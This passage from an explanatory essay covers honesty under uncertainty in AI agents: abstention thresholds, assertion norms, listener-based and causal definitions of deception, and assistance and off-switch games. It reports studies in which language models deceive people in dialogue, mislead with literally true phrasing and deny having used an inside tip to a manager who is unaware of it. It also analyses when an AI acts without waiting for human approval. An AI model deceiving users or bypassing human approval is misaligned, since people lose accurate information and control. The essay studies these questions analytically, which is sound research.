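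The 2026 article illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a wrong answer loses a point, it averages −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05. Under instructions never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining when its confidence was low.

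An agent trained perfectly under this grading scheme, which scores answers only as right or wrong, would always state its best guess, however improbable, and so would always be honest as Friedl and colleagues define it. Kalai and colleagues call the same behaviour bluffing. The disagreement is about what an unqualified answer conveys. If everyone understands that the agent must answer, as with a referee, a best guess misleads nobody. But a user who has asked for a fact and could have accepted "I don't know" will usually take an unqualified answer to be more than a best guess.

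Models may also guess despite some internal indication that they shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model produced its first word, they compared its leaning towards starting an answer with its leaning towards abstaining. The difference predicted fairly well whether a question was answerable, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. One would expect this from a model that has some information about whether it can answer but applies too low a threshold for answering.

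### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Telling a model how confident it must be to answer does not ensure that its answers meet that threshold. The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering, because the answers they gave were right less often than the threshold required. Having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed improved all four scores at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so the models could have made better use of what they knew.

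Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar result with a different prompt. They announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, asked the model for its confidence, and added general principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if b − (1 − b) is more than 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini originally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. This is a clear improvement, but 64% accuracy is still below the threshold, so the model would have scored higher by always abstaining.

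A model may get a low score of this kind because it applies the threshold to beliefs that are too confident, in which case its assertions are honest mistakes, or because it doesn't apply the threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three versions of each from successive stages of training. Moon stated the threshold with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 questions, averaged over the 12 versions. The last row is for a filter outside the model, described below.

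| Condition | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| External filter | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

The extra line changed the models' behaviour greatly, but the value of the threshold had little effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at 0.9 than at 0.5, although a higher threshold should make them abstain more.

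Moon also compared each model's responses to the same question at different thresholds. If a model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold it is given, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. On average the models did this on 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about three percentage points.

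A model that abstains on more than 90% of questions at every threshold might still be following the rule, if it assigns a low probability to its answers being right. OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, and when it had to answer them, it got only 32% right. Results from the external filter suggest that the models could have answered more. The filter prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true, uses graded examples to convert the response into a probability, and releases the answer if that probability exceeds t. At t = 0.5 it released 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. However, a filter that Moon calibrated on common trivia and then applied to the more obscure questions in PopQA did worse at t = 0.75 than never answering.

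Training on stated thresholds has had limited success. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds. But adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made either version answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt and found no consistent gain. They did better by leaving the model unchanged and training a second copy to judge its answers. On the TriviaQA dataset, this method answered 31% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20% and 23% for a simpler confidence filter. On a second dataset, it still scored lower than always abstaining would.

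For the small open models, then, an unhedged assertion is poor evidence that the model's confidence exceeds the threshold it was given. The four larger models at least responded to the threshold in the right direction. An outside filter can make a system's assertions more reliable by selecting which of the model's claims reach the user, but it doesn't change what the model itself tends to assert.

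### Knowledge, belief and lotteries

Philosophers have long asked when a speaker may assert something without hedging. According to Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, one should assert a claim only if one knows it. Zong and colleagues cite this norm as a motivation for the principles in their prompt. The weaker belief norm requires only that the speaker believe the claim. It is close to the usual definition of honesty, but it needs a rule for turning probabilities into beliefs, and the simplest is a threshold.

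The knowledge norm requires more than honesty. An agent can't know something false, so one that says "left" with credence 0.97 when the tiger is on the right breaks the norm, even though it said what it believed and had good evidence. The norm's supporters accept this and treat the speaker as blameless but mistaken.

Critics' best argument against a probability threshold is the lottery. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the probability that a given ticket has lost is 0.999 before anyone announces the result. It still seems wrong to tell its owner flatly "your ticket lost". Someone who has read the winning number in a newspaper may say so, even if newspapers misprint such numbers more than once in a thousand times. If that is right, high probability is not enough for assertion, and a claim can sometimes be more assertable than a more probable one. The knowledge norm explains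 the difference, because the newspaper reader knows that the ticket lost and the person relying on the odds does not.

The threshold rule also permits inconsistent assertions in the lottery case. At t = 0.99, an agent may assert of each of the 1,000 tickets that it has lost, and also assert that one of them has won. The agent can work out that these claims are inconsistent. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because for any t below 1, the same inconsistency arises in a lottery with more than 1 ÷ (1 − t) tickets.

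A defender of thresholds can reply that the flat claim about the ticket is objectionable because it suggests some source of information beyond the odds. But that explains the fault as misleading the listener, which is a different account of honesty. The knowledge norm is hard to apply to an agent with a belief state. The person with the odds and the person with the newspaper could both assign the claim a probability of 0.999, so b alone doesn't determine which of them may assert it. In the tiger problem, all the evidence is statistical. After ten growls from the left and none from the right, an agent that said "left" would be wrong about once in 34 million times. If growls are like lottery odds, the agent still may not say "left", however long it listens. If growls are like newspaper reports, a defender of the norm has to explain why by appealing to something other than b.

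Agents that report on their work face a more ordinary version of the lottery problem. Suppose a software agent makes ten independent claims in a summary and gives each a probability of 0.95. If the threshold for assertion is 0.9, it may assert all ten. But the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the agent may not assert that the summary is correct, and a reader who relies on all of it will be misled about four times in ten. For the whole summary to have a 0.95 chance of being correct, each claim would need a probability of about 0.995. If the claims are not independent, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95, and the reader can't work it out from ten unqualified claims. The agent could add that there is a 40% chance of at least one error, but it would then be reporting a probability instead of just asserting claims that meet the threshold.

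## The view that honesty depends on what the listener comes to believe

People usually ask questions to learn something, and a careful speaker can prevent that without saying anything false. Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" was true because it was in the present tense, but it implied that there had never been one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* uses the term "palter" for a true statement intended to imply a falsehood. Language models can mislead in a similar way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites work by Dogra and colleagues in which models used literally accurate phrasing to shift how people would interpret legislation.

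A rule that compares a speaker's words only with its beliefs allows all of this. The alternative is to judge a report by the belief it produces in the listener, and to call the report honest if that belief is accurate. For an agent with partial observations, "accurate" could mean close to the truth or close to what the agent's own evidence supports, and it matters a lot which meaning a definition uses.

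### The listener as an agent with a belief state

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, model the listener much as a POMDP models an agent. The listener has a prior belief b(s) about the state and a model of the speaker, π̂(m | s), which is the probability that the speaker would say m if the state were s. After hearing m, the listener updates by Bayes' rule:

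b′(s) ∝ π̂(m | s) × b(s)

The listener then takes the action with the highest expected reward under b′. When Abdulhai and colleagues need a specific π̂, they assume a naive listener, who believes that any fact the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard one growl from the left, so its belief is 0.85, and it says flatly that the tiger is on the left. The listener starts at even odds and treats statements as 99% reliable. The listener's new belief is

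(0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

With one action left, the listener expects opening the right-hand door to be worth 110 × 0.99 − 100 = 8.9, and opens it. Under the speaker's belief, opening it is worth −6.5. If the speaker had said "85%" and the listener had adopted that probability, the listener would also have valued opening the door at −6.5 and would have chosen to listen instead, which is worth −1.

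The flat assertion was the speaker's best guess and would have met a threshold of 0.8. It misled the listener because their π̂ describes a speaker that is nearly certain where the tiger is. A listener who knew that this speaker says "left" after a single growl would use 0.85 instead of 0.99 and reach a belief of 0.85 from the same words. On this view, the same sentence can be honest to one listener and dishonest to another.

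*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes deception, which concerns the listener's beliefs, from damage, which concerns the listener's decisions. A listener who would lose only 10 to the tiger should open the right-hand door whether their confidence that the tiger is behind the left-hand door is 0.85 or 0.99, so the flat assertion would make them overconfident but do no damage.

Listeners sometimes can't learn how much a speaker's words are worth, so it isn't always fair to make them responsible for doing so. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that model one another to a limited depth. An agent that reasons about its partner's goals but not its partner's beliefs can't correctly infer the intentions of a partner that reasons about both. At best, it can notice that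 the partner's behaviour doesn't fit its expectations and protect itself, for example by quitting the game. When the speaker understands the listener better than the reverse, there is a good case for holding the speaker responsible for what the listener comes to believe.

### Measuring the effect

Abdulhai and colleagues compared five measures of deception on about 24,500 conversations between language models. In each conversation, one model had private information and a goal, and the other was not told to be suspicious. In one task, a seller knew five facts about a house, such as whether it had a garage, and tried to persuade a buyer to visit. In the other three tasks, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over books, hats and balls. A language model judged the speaker's utterances and estimated what the listener believed after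 each one. Twenty people also rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of utterances the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | Judge's average rating of the utterances from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances the judge calls false | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | Average change in the listener's beliefs per utterance, in any direction | 0.74 |
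| Belief misalignment | Average increase per utterance in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth | 0.79 |

Belief misalignment is the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues propose. If φ lists the true facts as zeros and ones, and the speaker makes n utterances, it equals

( ‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖ ) ÷ n,

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences over all the facts. It agreed best with the human ratings, which suggests that people judge deception at least partly by its effect. Deceptive regret came second although it has an obvious flaw. In one conversation, a seller answered every question truthfully and left the buyer with no false beliefs, but scored high on deceptive regret because the buyer had learned so much.

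The paper's main result is that models deceive in about 26% of turns without being told to, which matches the average deception count over the four tasks. The paper also gives a figure of 43% for models trained with human feedback, but this appears to be an average misalignment score, not a share of turns. Misalignment scores are easy to misread because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. In the house task, the original scores ran from about −1 to 0.5, with negative scores meaning that the buyer's beliefs improved. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that did not change the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs would score about 0.67. The average score in this task was 0.42, so the typical buyer probably ended up closer to the truth.

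The scores can still be used to compare models, but some of the comparisons are strange. On the house task, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.67, which Abdulhai and colleagues take as a sign that such training can increase deception when deception helps with the task. But five of the same eight models scored higher when told to be honest with the buyer than when told to lie. The instruction-trained Llama scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models may overcorrect. The scores may also reflect a good deal besides deception, such as how much the buyer happened to ask.

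They then used belief misalignment as a penalty in reinforcement learning. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way had a belief misalignment score of 0.11 on the house task, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

This penalty is a flawed training signal for uncertain agents because it uses the plain distance from the truth, which rewards exaggeration here just as it does in a scoring rule. For the speaker whose confidence in "left" is 0.85, the expected distance between the listener's belief and the truth is 0.157 if saying "left" moves the listener to 0.99, but 0.255 if saying "85%" moves the listener to 0.85. The expected penalty is therefore lower for the flat assertion that sends the listener through the wrong door.

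Applying a proper scoring rule to the listener's belief removes the defect. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* suggests calling a signal deceptive if it lowers the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true state. For a speaker whose own confidence is 0.85, the expected value of this logarithm is −0.42 if the listener also ends at 0.85 and −0.70 if the listener ends at 0.99. A speaker rewarded by this logarithm does best to pass on exactly the confidence it has.

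### Deception in causal games

Both of these measures look only at the listener and the world. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed a definition that also considers the speaker's beliefs and intentions, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and apply to two small games. The setting is a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs in which arrows show what influences what. Such a model makes it possible to work out what an agent would have done if something had been different. A speaker S deceives a listener T about a proposition φ if

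- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

The definition infers belief and intention from behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The outcome counts as the reason if the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy were the outcome certain to happen anyway.

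Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It either holds its position or retreats, and an opponent sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for holding when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender. In equilibrium, the defender always holds and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

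Suppose the defender is weak. The opponent sees it hold and doesn't attack. The opponent would do the same if it had observed that the defender was strong, and would attack if it had observed that the defender was weak, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender holds in order to prevent the attack, because it would prefer to retreat and collect 3 instead of 2 if the opponent were certain not to attack. The defender doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would hold whatever it observed about itself. All three conditions are therefore met. But by the same test, the defender doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed its own type, because a purely behavioural test can't detect knowledge that doesn't affect what an agent does.

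For the speaker in the tiger problem, the test uses the payoffs to turn a probability into a yes-or-no belief. With one action left, an agent that had seen the tiger on the left would open the right-hand door. An agent that assigns "left" a probability of 0.85 listens instead, so it doesn't believe "left". If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were only 10, the agent would open the right-hand door at the same probability and would count as believing "left".

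Because the definition requires a false belief, whether the speaker deceives the listener depends partly on luck. When the speaker with a belief of 0.85 says "left", the tiger is on the left 85% of the time. In those cases the listener's belief is true, so there is no deception about the tiger, although the listener has taken the same bad gamble as when the tiger is on the right. Applying the definition to a different proposition, such as "the speaker has seen where the tiger is", avoids this problem. This proposition is false wherever the tiger is, the speaker doesn't believe it, and the listener would have acted differently on learning that it was false.

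Whether the speaker deceives then depends on why it said "left" instead of "85%". If it earns a reward whenever someone opens a door, and would have been willing to say "85%" if someone were certain to open one anyway, it intended the effect and so deceived the listener. If it says "left" because short answers earn more, it would have said "left" in either case, and it has misled the listener without deceiving anyone.

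### Four hard cases

Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of a true but misleading statement. A support agent is selling a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises a "responsive panel that feels intuitive and modern". The customer ends up with false beliefs about all three features. The deception count and deception rating detected nothing, because no single sentence was clearly false, but belief misalignment was high. Cases like this most favour judging reports by their effects. Under the causal definition, the statement is also deceptive if the agent chose its words to make the sale.

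In another example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a charity worker describes a planned kitchen but never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children or that it lacks the staff the donor imagines. They say that belief misalignment detects this omission because the score was positive, at 0.25. But their record of the donor's beliefs shows that the donor already held both false beliefs before the worker spoke, so these beliefs added nothing to the score, which measures change. The increase came from two other errors. In one of them, the donor supposedly stopped believing in the kitchen that the worker had just described.

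Sobel's definition of deception compares a message with the other messages the speaker could have sent, so it can count a silence as deceptive when it leaves a false belief in place. A measure of change in belief can never detect such a silence. Under Sobel's definition, a message m is deceptive if some other message n would have brought the listener closer to the truth, meaning that the belief after m is a mixture of the belief after n and a distribution that gives the true state no probability. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a software agent ran the tests, and the agent knows it didn't. If the agent says nothing about tests and the user stays at 70%, the silence is deceptive, because "I didn't run the tests" would have lowered that figure.

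This view counts too much as deception. An agent that has worked on a program knows many things that would improve some belief of the user's, and it would deceive by leaving out any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count even allowing a person to go on without a true belief as deception, while others reply that keeping people ignorant is different from making them mistaken. That distinction is hard to draw when beliefs come in degrees, because the user at 70% is partly ignorant and partly wrong. A workable rule probably has to consider which facts matter to the listener's decision and the drawbacks of mentioning them.

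The causal definition handles some cases of silence well. It requires the speaker to cause the listener's decision, but not the false belief behind it. So if a donor is already mistaken, a charity worker who keeps quiet to get the donation can count as deceiving them.

Suppose an agent hears two growls from the left and reports that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, so the listener opens the right-hand door. About 3% of the time, the tiger is behind that door. The report has then moved the listener away from the truth, which makes it deceptive under both belief misalignment and the logarithmic definition. That seems wrong, since the agent said what it believed and had good reason to believe it. A proper score is fair to such an agent when averaged over many reports, but it doesn't show whether a particular report was honest. The causal definition applies to individual reports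 and classifies this one as honest, because an agent at 0.97 would open the right-hand door itself and so believes what it says.

A listener can misread an accurate report. Suppose the listener heard the same growl as the speaker and is already at 0.85. The speaker says "85%", and the listener takes this as evidence of a second growl. The listener moves to 0.97 and opens the right-hand door, expecting 6.7, although the act is still worth −6.5 on the evidence. The speaker reported its probability exactly, so it was honest if honesty means reporting one's probabilities. On the listener-based view, it should have added that they had both heard the same growl.

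But if the speaker could give only a number, it would have to say 50% to leave this listener at 0.85, because the listener would treat 50% as no evidence either way. If reports were judged only by their effects, the speaker would then have to state a probability it doesn't hold. Abdulhai and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a seller falsely says that a small house is big and the buyer correctly concludes that it has many bedrooms. Sobel points out that exaggerated claims don't deceive an audience that expects and discounts them, but still calls them lies. A written report may also have many readers, and a figure adjusted for one of them will mislead the rest. These are good reasons for a standard of honesty to cover what the speaker says as well as what the listener concludes.

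### What intention adds

Intention separates the sincere error and the misreading from the sales talk. It also separates deliberate concealment from concealment by chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, but nothing in the system selects the concealment for its effect on anyone.

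A definition of deception that requires intention misses careless statements. A software agent that is 85% sure of a repair may write "the bug is fixed" because training has rewarded confident summaries. It may have no intention concerning the user, who then installs a program that, by the agent's own estimate, has a 15% chance of still containing the bug. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition for this sort of reason. It counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. That definition covers the careless summary if the system benefits from the user's trust, but it also covers a sincere mistake that happens to benefit the system.

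It is also hard to tell what a language model intends, because the tests depend on what the model would have done if it had held other beliefs or if other outcomes had been guaranteed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an experimenter who tries to change a model's belief may only get it to play a role, or may give it a reason to mislead.

Shkolnikov tried a more limited test, which varies what the listener already knows. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading agent that had acted on an inside tip, and were then asked whether they had received non-public information. If a model denies the tip because of what the denial will make its manager believe, it should have less reason to deny it to a manager who already knows. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when the manager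 didn't know than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These differences depended heavily on the wording of the question. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

So the listener's knowledge affected what the models preferred to say, as one would expect of a speaker that intends to mislead. Their aim is less clear. Telling the models to maximize returns made them more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. An agent that concealed the tip for money should have become less inclined to conceal it in that case. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below the intended standard.

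## The view that a report is an action chosen for its value

People usually want accurate beliefs because they have decisions to make. If a speaker and a listener want the same outcome, the speaker may not need a separate rule of honesty. It can treat a report like any other action, estimate what the listener would do with and without the report, and speak when the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Honest reports would then follow from good planning, just as the agent in the tiger problem listens before opening a door even though no rule requires it.

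### The value of a message

Let b be the speaker's belief, a₀ what the listener would do without the message m, and aₘ what the listener would do after it. The value of the message is

Σₛ b(s) × [ R(s, aₘ) − R(s, a₀) ] − cost of m.

The speaker uses its own probabilities to value the outcomes, but it needs a model of the listener to predict the two acts.

Suppose a human in the tiger problem has one action left and adopts whatever probability the agent reports. The human can open a door or walk away with a reward of zero. Opening the right-hand door is then worthwhile only if the probability that the tiger is on the left is above 100/110, or about 0.91. The table shows the value of a report if reporting has no penalty.

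| Agent's belief in "left" | Human's belief beforehand | Act without the report | Act after the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.50 | walk away | walk away | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | open right-hand door | walk away | 6.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.50 | walk away | open right-hand door | 6.7 |

In the first row, the human will walk away anyway, so saying "85%" doesn't change the outcome. In the second, an out-of-date report has left the human ready to open the right-hand door, which is worth −6.5 by the agent's estimate, so saying "85%" avoids that loss. The agent therefore has reason to report its uncertainty only when doing so could change what the human does. If speaking has any downside, the agent in the first row should keep quiet, even though speaking would leave the human better informed.

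An agent is rarely sure what its listener will do. Suppose the human in the second row is about to open the door with probability k, and will otherwise walk away. Saying "85%" is then worth 6.5k. If speaking subtracts 0.1, the agent should speak when k is above about 1.5%. Uncertainty about the listener thus favours disclosure when mistakes are serious.

### Planning what to say

In *How to Do Things with Words*, Gmytrasiewicz (2020) turns this idea into a general model, the communicative interactive POMDP. In an interactive POMDP, an agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world and about the other agent, including its beliefs and wants. The communicative version adds messages, which are actions for the sender and observations for the receiver. Each message gives a probability distribution over some of the things the agents have beliefs about, and an agent may also stay silent. A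 message need not match its sender's beliefs, so agents can lie whenever lying has a higher expected value.

A listener must therefore consider why the speaker would send a given message. Let θ be a possible model of the speaker, including its beliefs and payoffs. Leaving out physical actions and new observations, the listener's update is

b′(s, θ) ∝ Pr(m | θ) × b(s, θ).

The term Pr(m | θ) measures the speaker's sincerity. In the listener models described earlier, it was an assumption about how reliable the speaker is. Here the listener derives it by working out which messages would benefit a speaker of type θ and giving higher probability to those with higher expected value. But the speaker may also be modelling the listener, so this reasoning could continue forever. Gmytrasiewicz stops it after a fixed number of levels, at an agent that has no model of anyone else and takes messages literally.

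In the paper's version of the tiger problem, two agents face the same doors. If both open the safe door, each gets 20. If both open the tiger's door, each loses 50, and if they open different doors, each loses 100. Growls are only 60% reliable. An agent that hears only "left" and receives no messages needs seven growls to reach a belief of 0.94 that the tiger is on the left, which takes until the eighth step. If the other agent is sincere and hears the same sequence, the two exchange messages and reach that belief by the fifth step. The messages also make each agent more confident that the other isn't about to open the wrong door.

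After hearing a second growl, the agent receives the message "0.6" and moves its belief to 0.77. That is the right belief after three growls, because the agent knows that a sincere partner at 0.6 has heard one growl itself. The agent also tracks which evidence its own messages have already given its partner, so it doesn't count the same growl twice when the partner reports its belief. A listener who took the number at face value could miss the partner's growl or count the same growl twice.

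Planning of this kind is at least as hard as planning in an ordinary POMDP. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) simplifies the problem by assuming that the listener only watches and that nothing in the environment is hidden. It shows that finding the best policy is still PSPACE-hard. In one of its examples, a robot sorts rubbish and sometimes accidentally drops an item into the wrong bin. An observer can't tell whether the robot slipped or misidentified the item. The robot can announce which bin it is aiming for, but each announcement carries a penalty, so it has to decide when to make one.

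The search-and-rescue robot of Chitnis and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty because it can't misreport its probabilities and only has to choose what to mention. Among the plans that let it act as well as possible in the world, it picks the one whose messages the human operator will score most highly. The score depends on how much a message reduces the entropy of the operator's belief, with more weight on the things the operator cares about. The robot learns these preferences by occasionally sending a random fact and seeing how the operator scores it. An operator who dislikes interruptions can give negative scores to messages that contain too little information.

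But a report can improve a decision while making the listener less certain. In the second row of the table, saying "85%" raises the entropy of the human's belief from 0.20 to 0.42. If the score is the reduction in entropy, this report scores −0.22 even though it saves 6.5, and no choice of weights makes the score positive. A robot that maximized only this score would say nothing, and the human would open the door. A score based on the listener's decisions would avoid this fault, but the robot would need to know what those decisions are.

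### Shared goals without full disclosure

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows when an agent with exactly the same goals as its user would tell the user everything relevant if speaking took no time or resources. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how that payoff depends on what happens. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes one action when another, with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, would have given the human more information.

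The best assistant sometimes reveals its own failures. In one game, the assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. With no log of the installation, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant first switches logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, so the average payoff is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with the human's observations if it has observed nothing the human hasn't.

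An assistant that knows more than the human may need to hide information. In one game, the human asks for a list of the available versions of a package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the system. It can remove entries from the list but can't add comments. Its best policy is to remove the versions that don't work, so that the human chooses one that does. A human who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Without knowing the policy, the human still makes a good choice but may wrongly conclude that the missing versions don't exist. If the assistant could send messages without limit or penalty, it would not need to hide anything.

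Human error can also make it worthwhile to withhold information. In a third game, a human chooses between two options for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the human a manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which option is better. The human is more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value seems larger. If the better option appears to be worth d more, the human picks it with probability e^(βd) ÷ (1 + e^(βd)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The table shows the results for β = 1.

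| What the human reads | Apparent difference d | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, if the better option is worth 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, if the better option is worth 7 | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual gives an average of 3.86, slightly less than the summary. A human who learns that little is at stake becomes careless, and greater care when the stakes are high doesn't make up for it. The assistant therefore does better by leaving out something true and relevant. But the advantage depends on how error-prone the human is. At β = 0.5 the manual is better, averaging 3.71 compared with 3.52. An assistant that misjudged its user would withhold the values and make the outcome worse.

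Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, ask when an AI should let a human stop it. The AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the AI off. In their main example, the action is to run code that deletes files. The human knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether the code suits the old or the new system. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer.

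If the AI always waits, the human can do no better than approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The human follows the same rule as before, but can now infer from the wait that the code is new, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. If the AI could say which kind of code it had, it could always wait, and the average would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.

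So a full report restores the human's control, but a partial one may not. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI can observe one of three things. When it can send no messages, it always waits for approval. When it can choose between two messages, it uses them to distinguish two of the observations and acts without approval on the third, so it may wait arbitrarily rarely. With three messages, it can report everything, and it again always waits. (With the printed payoffs, always waiting is equally good in the two-message case, but increasing one payoff by half makes acting on the third observation strictly better.) A software agent that has to fit a day's work into a three-line summary is similarly limited in what it can report. Allowing it a slightly longer summary could lead it to leave fewer decisions to the user.

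### Conflicting goals

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The classic analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the speaker knows a value the listener doesn't and wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat different. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the speaker reports only which of several ranges the value falls in, because an exact report wouldn't be credible. The ranges tend to become fewer and wider as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

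Suppose a software agent assigns probability x to its repair working, and x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user wants to act on x, but the agent wants the user to act on x + 0.1. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the number the user acts on and the number it wants the user to act on. If the user believed exact reports, the agent would add 0.1 to every report, and the user would learn to subtract it. The most informative equilibrium has just two reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the user acts on the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At x = 0.3 the agent wants the user to act on 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower report and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

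If the agent wanted to add only 0.05, three ranges would be possible. If it wanted to add 0.25 or more, the user could learn nothing from its reports. The vague reports in the example are true, and an agent that is honest by choice could give the same ones. But a user who sees only "above 0.3" has less information than an agent bound to report its probability would have provided. The agent is also worse off, because the user's action is on average further from the one the agent wants.

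### Deciding when to ask

An agent can also tell its user that it is uncertain by asking a question. By the same calculation, a question is worth asking if the answer could change the agent's actions enough to justify interrupting the user.

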